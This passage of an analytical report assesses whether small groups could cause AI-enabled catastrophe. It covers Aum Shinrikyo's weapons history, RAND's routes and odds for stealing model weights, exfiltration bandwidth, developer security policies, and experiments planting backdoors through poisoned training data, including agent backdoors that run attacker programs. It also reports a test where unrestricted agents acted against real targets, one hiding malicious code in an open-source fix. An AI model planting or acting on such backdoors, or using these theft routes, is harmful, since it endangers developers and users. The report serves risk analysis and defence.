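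Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in a residential district of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring 140, according to the Japanese Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The agency counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo, while The Japan Times (2025) gives 14 dead and over 6,000 injured. The death counts differ partly because some victims died later. The World's *30 years since Japan’s worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) reports a dozen deaths on the day and two afterwards. Japan executed Asahara and 12 other senior members in 2018.

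### Why Aum achieved so little

Comparing Aum's billion dollars with the 22 deaths it caused exaggerates its failure, because the cult spent only millions on unconventional weapons and spread its efforts over some strange projects. Members visited the Nikola Tesla archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines. The cult also bought land in Australia, where it intended to prospect for uranium.

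The fullest evidence on the cult's weapons work comes from a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, for the Washington research institute CNAS (2011). His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. Danzig said at the launch that biological work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) also reports his finding that leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara.

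*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) puts more of the blame for Aum's failures on the organisation, citing its capricious leadership, unchallenged fantasies and the constraints of its ideology. The mouse test supports this view, because it showed that the poison did not work and Aum sent out the trucks regardless. Better technical advice, from an AI or anyone else, would have helped only if somebody had been willing to tell Asahara bad news.

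The police also disrupted Aum's weapons programmes more than they realised. Danzig's team called their pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", yet occasional police action frightened it into shelving the programmes several times. In autumn 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Members thought a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities, which the police had not known about.

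How reassuring this is depends on whether other groups would fail in the same way. Bleek thinks Aum's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of biological weapons, so a better-run group might do better. But much of his evidence is what convicted members remembered more than a decade later, and they may have had reasons to make the programme sound more hopeless than it was.

### RISE, the Unabomber and the anthrax letters

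RISE, a much smaller group active in the United States in 1972, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened survivors. The journalist Koerner writes on his blog that one leader, Allen Schwandner, planned for sixteen members in eight male-female pairs. The plot collapsed, and Schwandner and his partner Stephen Pera fled to Cuba, where they went to prison. RISE had a more extreme aim than Aum, so an assessment based on stated intentions alone would rank it as more dangerous, but it had almost none of Aum's resources.

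Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial civilisation. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs, many of which he sent by post. He worked alone, so he had no accomplices who could betray him, and he evaded the FBI for 17 years. But he wanted people to read his ideas, and after newspapers published his manifesto, his brother recognised the writing and alerted the authorities.

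In 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and members of Congress, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, one insider did what Aum's biological programme had failed to do, because his job had already given him the organism and the skill.

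Drawing on University of Maryland databases of unconventional attacks, Binder (2025) reports in *Foundational Datasets* that sophisticated biological work by non-state actors is extremely uncommon and appears only in crimes involving insiders. For AI companies, this is a reason to worry more about a trusted employee than about a large and wealthy cult. The anthrax letters show that an insider can have the means for an attack. They are not an example of an insider who wanted mass destruction, however, because they went to chosen recipients, and someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would hardly have picked that method.

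### Ideologies that could favour destruction

Kallenborn and Ackerman, who describe how terrorism could lead to catastrophe, also identify three beliefs that could plausibly unite a group around ending humanity or civilisation.

Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Versions exist within most major religions, as well as in new religious movements and groups that expect salvation from extraterrestrials. Examples include Aum, the UFO cult Heaven's Gate, and an American far-right Christian group called the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord. Most believers wait for God or some other force to destroy the world. The danger comes from those who think they must do it themselves, and a group can move from waiting to acting within a few years, as Aum did under Asahara.

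Some extreme environmentalists value the rest of nature so highly that they want to remove humanity, or at least civilisation. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto describes humankind as a "virus" and a "cancer". In 1989 an article in *Earth First! Journal* called for research into a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would kill millions. Kaczynski was less extreme, since he wanted to abolish industrial society rather than humanity.

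The third possible motive comes from moral philosophy. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. On the strong version of this view, painlessly ending all life could count as a kindness, because nobody would be left to suffer. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this as an objection to the theory in 1958, using the figure of a "benevolent world-exploder". Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted the view.

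These beliefs also affect the choice of weapon. RISE needed a habitable planet for its eight couples, and a group that kills for the sake of wildlife would avoid anything that poisoned the biosphere. A strong negative utilitarian would have no such reason to hold back. Investigators could in principle use these differences to predict which technologies each kind of group is likely to pursue, but the belief systems are rare and many of their adherents never do more than write about them.

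### How often attempts succeed

Binder's main database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents covers 1990 to 2024 and is limited to non-state actors with a known or suspected ideological motive. It includes attacks as well as plots that people abandoned or the authorities stopped.

| CBRN events, 1990–2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| All plots, attempts and attacks | 593 |
| Attempted or completed attacks | 284 (48% of events) |
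| Attempted or completed attacks with a biological agent | 28 |
| Attacks with confirmed deaths from the agent | 65 (23% of attacks) |
| Confirmed deaths | 546 |
| Confirmed injuries | at least 5,845 |

The database counts an event as a "success" if it got as far as an attempted attack, so a truck that sprayed harmless liquid over Tokyo would qualify. By that measure, cults succeeded 61% of the time and right-wing extremists 9%. Fewer than a quarter of the attacks are confirmed to have killed anyone, and the average is about two deaths per attack. These figures are certainly too low, since the toll is unknown in dozens of cases and the Japanese government has paid benefits to more than 5,800 victims of the Tokyo attack alone. But no plausible correction would bring the deaths from any of these attacks near the 15% of the world's population in Bostrom's definition of devastation.

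Ideologically motivated events have generally become rarer since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. The database shows no attempted biological attacks since 2011 except those using toxins. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency, which makes them closer to improvised warfare than to plots against humanity.

An older survey, Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, revised 2001), provides a check on the biological cases. Carus examined 54 alleged cases of terrorists using, acquiring or threatening to use biological agents in the twentieth century, and could substantiate 27. He found abundant evidence that some people had wanted to cause mass casualties but lacked the ability. Together, the two surveys suggest that few people seek mass death and that those few have usually lacked the skill to cause it.

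After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Bergen (2026), in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that officials might have doubted al-Qaeda could carry out a large attack with weapons of mass destruction if they had known more about past attempts. In his view, even Aum, despite its scientists and money, had only weapons of mass disruption, which spread panic and killed relatively few people.

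Binder's team also tracks individual attackers. Twelve of them, all with purely criminal motives, killed 203 people, an average of 17 each, which is more than died in the Tokyo subway attack. Only one of the 12 is known to have had an advanced education. Individuals can evidently kill a dozen or so people without the backing of a billion-dollar cult. This does not show that they could kill millions, because a crude poisoning harms only the people exposed to it.

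Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots to use unconventional weapons, and at least 12 of those led to a plot with conventional weapons. An AI model that refuses to help with a pathogen may therefore prevent the worst outcome without preventing an attack.

### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Its importance in weapons work is one of the main reasons to expect future groups to fail as Aum did. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes an example from the Soviet anthrax programme. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received samples and detailed instructions from the Russian facility that had designed the weapon, but its staff could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process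 to the local equipment and conditions then took three more years, and the whole effort took five.

Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know what they are doing right. Some exists only in a team that has worked together, and is lost when the team splits up. Secrecy makes both kinds harder to acquire. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria for fear that investigators would trace its purchases, and it could hardly ask outside specialists why its cultures had failed. Confining its secrets to a tight inner circle also excluded people who might have corrected its mistakes.

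The Soviet case is limited evidence about terrorists, because they would not need a military product made in industrial quantities. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that analysts have overrated the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed for a large bomb. They also report that AI models from 2024 could put into words much of the supposedly tacit guidance for a biological project, though only trials with novices can show whether verbal guidance is enough to carry out the work.

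The Norwegian example supports Danzig's distinction at least as well as it supports theirs. The man was evidently Anders Breivik, and he succeeded at chemistry. His manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained anthrax or the means to spread it. The case shows that a patient person working alone can learn more than experts might expect, but not that the same patience would be enough in biology.

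### How techniques spread from conflicts

Armed groups have taken up drones much faster than biological weapons. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* reports that the Mexican defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Most involve cheap commercial drones that drop explosives. One cartel has a drone unit with its own insignia. Drones still kill far fewer people in Mexico than firearms do, and their main effect has been to frighten villagers into leaving their homes.

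*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses these figures to illustrate how wars teach skills that online instructions cannot, such as evading countermeasures. It cites reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, but acknowledges that attacks had risen before those reports appeared. The steepest increase, from 5 to 107, came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The cartels may well have learned from earlier wars or by themselves. War on the Rocks describes Latin American criminals as innovators in their own right, citing Colombian underwater drones.

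The figures are better evidence of how fast a group can adopt a finished product. A commercial drone works on arrival and costs little, and its owner can practise in the open without attracting much notice. When a flight fails, the pilot knows at once and can try again the next day. Aum's biologists had none of these advantages. Using an AI model for propaganda, fraud or hacking resembles flying a drone in these respects, and similar growth there would not be surprising. However, someone who uses a model to plan laboratory work must still carry out that work.

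### The limits of the record

By Bleek's count, only Aum and the sender of the 2001 letters are known to have tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon without state backing. Neither caused mass deaths, but if each attempt had an even chance of killing thousands, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both failed. The hundreds of other events in Binder's database do little to narrow the uncertainty about how likely such attempts are to succeed, because most of the people involved were not attempting anything comparable.

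Secrecy also distorts the numbers. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon, and according to Carus the first official account of the attack appeared only in 1997. A senior American law enforcement official told the Senate investigators that before the subway attack Aum's members "weren't on our radar screen". Binder's team uses only public sources, and more than a third of the individuals it lists operated in the United States, probably because American courts publish more than others. Attacks that nobody notices are mostly failures, like Aum's trucks in 1990, so probably more people have tried than the record suggests, and a smaller share of them have succeeded.

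AI could make this history a poor guide by removing some of the barriers that caused past groups to fail. Aum's virologist could have used a capable model to learn what he did not know about bacteria, but the model could not have supplied a dangerous strain or made Asahara listen. A future group with better leadership than Aum, or with an insider, would need help with fewer barriers.

AI may also make such groups harder to detect. Investigators have traditionally watched for unusual purchases, movements of trained people and suspicious laboratory activity. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, points out that generative AI leaves the physical constraints in place but changes where the early learning happens. Aum had to recruit scientists and send members abroad to look for ideas. A group that asked its first questions to a model running on its own computer would give the police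 much less to notice.

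## Security analyses of whether a small group could obtain a frontier model

A group that wants a capable model on its own computers can steal one, download one or build one. A thief can get the newest model but has to get past the security of the company that made it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but it will usually be some months behind the best. A group that trains its own model doesn't have to rely on a company having weak security or releasing its weights, but it has to pay for the training.

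### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the fullest public analysis of theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report lists 38 routes by which an attacker might get closer to a model's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff or storming the building. Most of the routes had already worked against a real organisation. The list also includes some that experts thought likely to appear soon, and a few that several experts vouched for but could not support with public evidence.

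RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity (OC) and defines five security levels (SL). Each level describes the protection a company would need against attackers in the grade with the same number.

| Grade | Resources for one operation | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
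| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
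| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, state support | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Non-state actors belong almost entirely in OC1 to OC3, because the definitions of the top two grades include help that only a state can give, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Money alone is not enough to reach those grades. Aum Shinrikyo had enough assets for an OC5 budget, but it lacked both the specialists and the decades of infrastructure that OC5 requires.

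OC3 covers both a gang of ten hackers and a resentful researcher, though they have little in common. RAND groups them because robust protection against either costs about the same, but the measures only partly overlap. A company could therefore spend enough to reach SL3 and still be exposed to one of them if it chose the wrong measures.

A company can meet much of SL1 by using modern commercial software and cloud providers. At SL2 it also keeps its weights on servers, never on laptops, and follows the industry's best practice everywhere. RAND (2024) points out that SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 addresses this risk by giving fewer people access to the weights and requiring them to use restricted software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and an attacker who gets through one layer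 of defence faces a second, independent one. These protections make SL3 the important threshold for theft by non-state actors.

### How likely each step is to succeed

RAND's experts scored each route for each grade of attacker, and the researchers revised the scores over several rounds of comments and workshops. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The table shows six of the 38 routes, and its last row gives a count across all of them.

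| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw that nobody else knows about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with outside code that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an accomplice hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
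| Routes (of 38) with a score of 4 or 5 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

The largest proportional jump is from OC2, an individual hacker with good odds on only two routes, to OC3, a leading criminal group with good odds on 13. The table is also relevant to keti-1's suggestion that a malicious person could join an AI laboratory and behave decently. The experts thought a criminal group would probably fail to get an accomplice hired, but would probably succeed in bribing someone who already worked there.

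An attack counts as a success in these scores if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain, so the scores do not measure the chance of stealing a model. The assumed victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, which a frontier developer ought to exceed. Each score is also for the member of the grade best suited to that route, so we can infer little from the 4 for bribery about a terrorist organisation with no contacts in the industry.

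Suppose a theft takes four independent steps, each with a score of 4. The chance of completing all four is between 0.6⁴ and 0.8⁴, or 13% to 41%. If each step has a score of 3, the range is 3% to 13%. An attacker who fails at one step may be able to try another route, which raises the odds, and better defences lower them. The scores are therefore much more useful for deciding which routes to block than for forecasting a theft.

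The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger. They agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, whose most advanced operations often stay secret, so the scores for OC1 to OC3 are better grounded. But all the scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that some could change quickly.

AI is one reason these odds may have changed. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a July test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access with their normal safeguards removed. In ten of 122 runs, the models took action against real targets. One agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine fix to an open-source project. RAND's experts had given amateurs no more than a 20% chance of succeeding with that kind of attack. The agent picked the wrong target, so the episode is poor evidence that such attacks would work, but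 an amateur with an unrestricted model would no longer need to know how to attempt one.

### Copying and running the weights

A thief who reaches a model's weights still has to get them out. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 4.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

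Even a limit of 1 megabit a second could leave enough capacity to serve customers, because text takes up little data. Models produce text in tokens, which average about four characters, so a thousand people each receiving 30 tokens a second would use just under 1 megabit a second in total. A company could in principle cap each group of servers near that rate. But if it had 100 such groups and a thief could use all their allowances at once, the theft would take less than two days instead of 185, so the company has to monitor the total as well. At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing such limits in hardware, so that an intruder who has taken over the software cannot lift them.

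Network limits do not stop someone with physical access from carrying out 2 terabytes of data on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. This is partly why RAND's SL3 includes regular sweeps of data centres for unauthorised devices.

Running the stolen model takes much less equipment than training it did. A server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, holds 1.5 terabytes. Two such servers have room for the weights and about a terabyte of working memory. A thief who accepted some loss of quality could compress each weight to half a byte and use one server.

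RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took thousands of chip-years, at a reported cost of $78 million. Sixteen chips of the same kind would take more than 60 years to do each thousand chip-years of work. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy at least 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words. Someone who stole the weights would also need the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, but RAND thinks an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

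Two servers are enough for a group that wants a model's extended help with one plot, but far too few to overtake a company that can run thousands of copies at once.

### What developers promise

Anthropic has based its security commitments on the kind of attacker they should stop. In May 2025 it introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Under its policy that month, the test was whether the company was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights."

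Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For defence against states, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research or stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 alone, arguing that the danger to society depends on every developer and that the least careful ones would set the pace if the others stopped.

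Anthropic's current policy is weaker than its first version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the current version, the company would still delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound for a race between companies, but it is less reassuring about theft, because a company's weights are just as useful to a thief when its rivals are careless.

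ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but differ in whether they cover insiders. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, ASL-3 covers criminal groups, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders, and states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, including senior researchers, so ASL-3 seems to fall between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. The exclusion of insiders matters because skilled employees are the non-state attackers with the best chance of success.

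Anthropic also reported in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop the attackers it had excluded. This is the clearest recent statement of the state of the industry's security, though it is one company's assessment of itself and its competitors. The published report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the controls are as a whole.

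Anthropic's plans go further than ASL-3. The July policy sets the company a goal of logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic advises the industry that developers should be able to show that even a malicious employee with the highest access, up to the chief executive, could not do much more harm because of the model. Neither the goal nor the advice describes protection that already exists.

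Other developers' commitments vary, as Zhang found when he compared twelve safety policies. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American schemes for enforcing security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that security will probably be uneven if AI companies regulate themselves, and that government-enforced standards offer the best prospect of stopping state attackers, but at the highest cost to the industry. Unevenness matters more for theft than for most hazards, because a criminal who wants any one of five similar models will look for the company with the worst security, and improvements at the other four won't stop him.

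Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is renting computing power from more suppliers, some with less mature security than others. It is also checking customers more strictly and making it harder for rivals to train on its models' output. Those measures reduce misuse, but they also make stolen weights more valuable to people who can no longer get what they want through an account.

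### Stealing ideas instead of weights

A thief could also take the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It identifies 44 routes for theft, most of which carry over from the earlier report. Six are new, and several of those involve watching, overhearing or questioning people.

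Ideas are harder to protect than weights because many of them are small. An expert could explain the idea behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all modern language models, over the phone. Limits on outgoing data would not stop such a conversation. The 20 specialists who advised the RAND team worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal information by accident. They judged several routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords and careless former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore emphasise compartmentalisation most, which means telling each person only the parts of the work they need to know.

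Small groups are less dangerous than the ease of stealing ideas suggests, because most of these ideas are useless to someone who can't train a large model. A thief who learned early how to train models on human feedback, the technique that made chatbots helpful, would still have needed a language model to apply it to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a poorly equipped thief could sell an insight to someone with more resources. If such a group contributed to a catastrophe, it would most likely be as a supplier to a state or a company.

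Methods for improving a finished model are an exception. They are often cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think they could let small teams or even individuals get much more out of a model that anyone can download. A terrorist group that stole such a method could use it to improve an open-weight model without obtaining a frontier company's weights.

### Downloading a model

For most groups, downloading an open-weight model is the obvious choice because it takes no hacking and no accomplice. Running one requires the same hardware as running a stolen model of equal size, and smaller open-weight models need much less.

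The disadvantage of open-weight models is that they lag the frontier by six months to a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Zhang cites. Some observers think the gap has narrowed further. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, as equal in capability to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. This is one person's impression, unsupported by test results. The gap also varies by task, so an open-weight model could lag by several months on average but be nearly level in one dangerous field and much further behind in another.

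If openly available models lag the frontier by six months to a year, a stolen frontier model keeps its advantage for roughly that long. Copying the hypothetical model at 1 megabit a second would take 185 days, which would use up the whole advantage if the lag is six months. The thief could have waited and downloaded an equally good model. A company that cannot prevent theft can therefore still make it pointless for many thieves by slowing it down.

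Theft is more attractive when nobody plans to release the most capable model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models for internal use only (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A group could not rent such a model through an account or download it, and might not know that it existed, though an insider would. If the first AGI spends months inside the company that built it, only insiders and successful intruders will be able to misuse it during that time.

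A lag measured in months may also understate the difference in ability. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the leading companies could make as much progress in six months as they now make in several years, and a six-month-old model would be much weaker by comparison. But an open-weight model can be dangerous without matching the frontier, as long as it is good enough for the attack in question.

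Downloading also depends on developers continuing to release open-weight models, which are expensive to train. Developers could stop for commercial reasons or because a government told them to. A group without the skill to steal a model would then have to wait until it could afford to build one.

### Building a model

The price of training a model of a given ability falls quickly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an older estimate of about threefold, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. The table applies both rates to a training run that costs $1 billion today.

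| Years from now | Cost at a threefold yearly gain | Cost at a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $0.8 million |

At the faster rate, a wealthy cult could afford the run after two years and a moderately successful criminal gang after three. After four years, the two estimates differ sixteenfold.

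Both columns understate what a small group would have to spend. They cover the final training run but leave out the staff, the data and the failed experiments that come before it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, and many people took this for the full cost of building the model. DeepSeek said that the figure excluded its earlier research, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A group would also have to know the improved methods to benefit from them, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret. Costs should therefore fall more slowly for outsiders than for insiders, unless the secrets leak.

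A group that waits for prices to fall before copying a frontier model will not catch up with the leading developers if current trends continue. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this makes effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grow about fifteenfold a year. After two years at that rate, the leading models would have 225 times the effective compute of the model the group was copying, or 900 times if efficiency improved sixfold a year.

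The existence of better models elsewhere is a serious obstacle for someone who hopes to seize power with an AGI, but much less of one for someone who wants to release a pathogen, since it does not make that task harder. If an AGI cost $1 billion to train and the cost fell sixfold each year, training the same system would cost less than $5 million three years later. Whether that led to disaster would depend largely on what governments and companies had done with their own, better systems in the meantime.

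For now, building a model is the least likely of the three routes. A group with $28 million and two years to wait could have downloaded a comparable model for free at least a year earlier. Falling costs matter mainly because they limit how long secrecy can last. Even if every developer stopped publishing weights and never lost any, the ability to make a dangerous model would still spread, but more slowly.

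Governments can identify today's frontier developers by their enormous budgets, but if the ability to train dangerous models spread to people with less money, rules based on spending might miss them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its proposals for regulating advanced AI that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggested that the law might eventually have to define them by what they can do. The law would then cover a cheap but dangerous model, but a regulator would still have to find out that somebody had trained it.

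## Experiments on corrupting a model through its training data

A group that can neither steal nor build a frontier model may still be able to influence one, because developers train their models largely on text that strangers have put on the web. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of mostly public documents. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, mostly private collections to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use software tools. Outsiders can usually influence only pretraining, but dishonest customers can also influence post-training if the company trains on users' ratings of answers.

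### From damage to disloyalty

Banerjee and Aarne rank the kinds of corruption by difficulty. They place systematic bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government, between crude damage and a backdoor.

| Corruption | Effect | Inside access | How testers might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded ability | The model does worse work in general | Not required | Ordinary performance tests |
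| Systematic bias | The model favours one side of an issue | Not required | Repeated questions on the issue |
| Backdoor | The model misbehaves when a trigger is present | Not required for simple ones | Very difficult without the trigger |
| Secret loyalty | The model advances someone's interests in many situations | Probably required | No reliable method yet |

Someone with inside access could also alter the weights directly. Random changes cause a sudden drop in performance that is easy to notice when the model is compared with the developer's saved copies. Replacing the whole model with a poisoned one trained elsewhere would be harder to notice.

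### What 250 documents can do

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, often 0.1%. Under that assumption, most attackers could not supply enough text to poison the largest models, because those models train on so much data.

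The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

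A larger model sees more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They found the same in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), where the backdoor made two chat models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

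The experiment did not test whether 250 web pages could take over any AI system, though it is often quoted as if it had. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not measure how many would have reached it from the web. They tested no model above 13 billion parameters and did not check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest misbehaviour a model could learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

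Anthropic, which took part in the research, adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would train on one particular page could simply make that page longer.

### Whether larger models are easier to corrupt

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested larger models, but only in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on data designed to remove their safeguards, give them a political slant or plant a hidden behaviour. On average, the larger models picked up harmful behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the link with model size was statistically significant for harmful answers and political slant.

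In one family, Gemma-2, larger models seemed more resistant. If so, vulnerability does not have to grow with size, and something about how Google trained Gemma-2 might be worth copying. The main trend, toward greater vulnerability in larger models, is bad news for companies that let customers or contractors supply fine-tuning data. It is less relevant to attacks by outsiders, who can seldom tamper with that data.

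### Whether the poison survives later training

When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned model from the language-switching experiment on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Two studies from 2026 tracked the effects of poisoned pretraining data through post-training and got different results.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. One version was triggered by an odd string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and the other by ordinary text that would already be on the target's computer. The table covers the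 more effective of two poison designs. It gives the share of test requests on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Odd string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, which was stronger in the larger models. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability, so a developer relying on those tests would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

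Counting 32 tries as a success if at least one works makes sense for an attacker who can reach many users, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If every try were equally likely to work, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per try, and 10.5% to about one in 290. The true averages could be higher, since some requests probably trigger the backdoor more easily than others.

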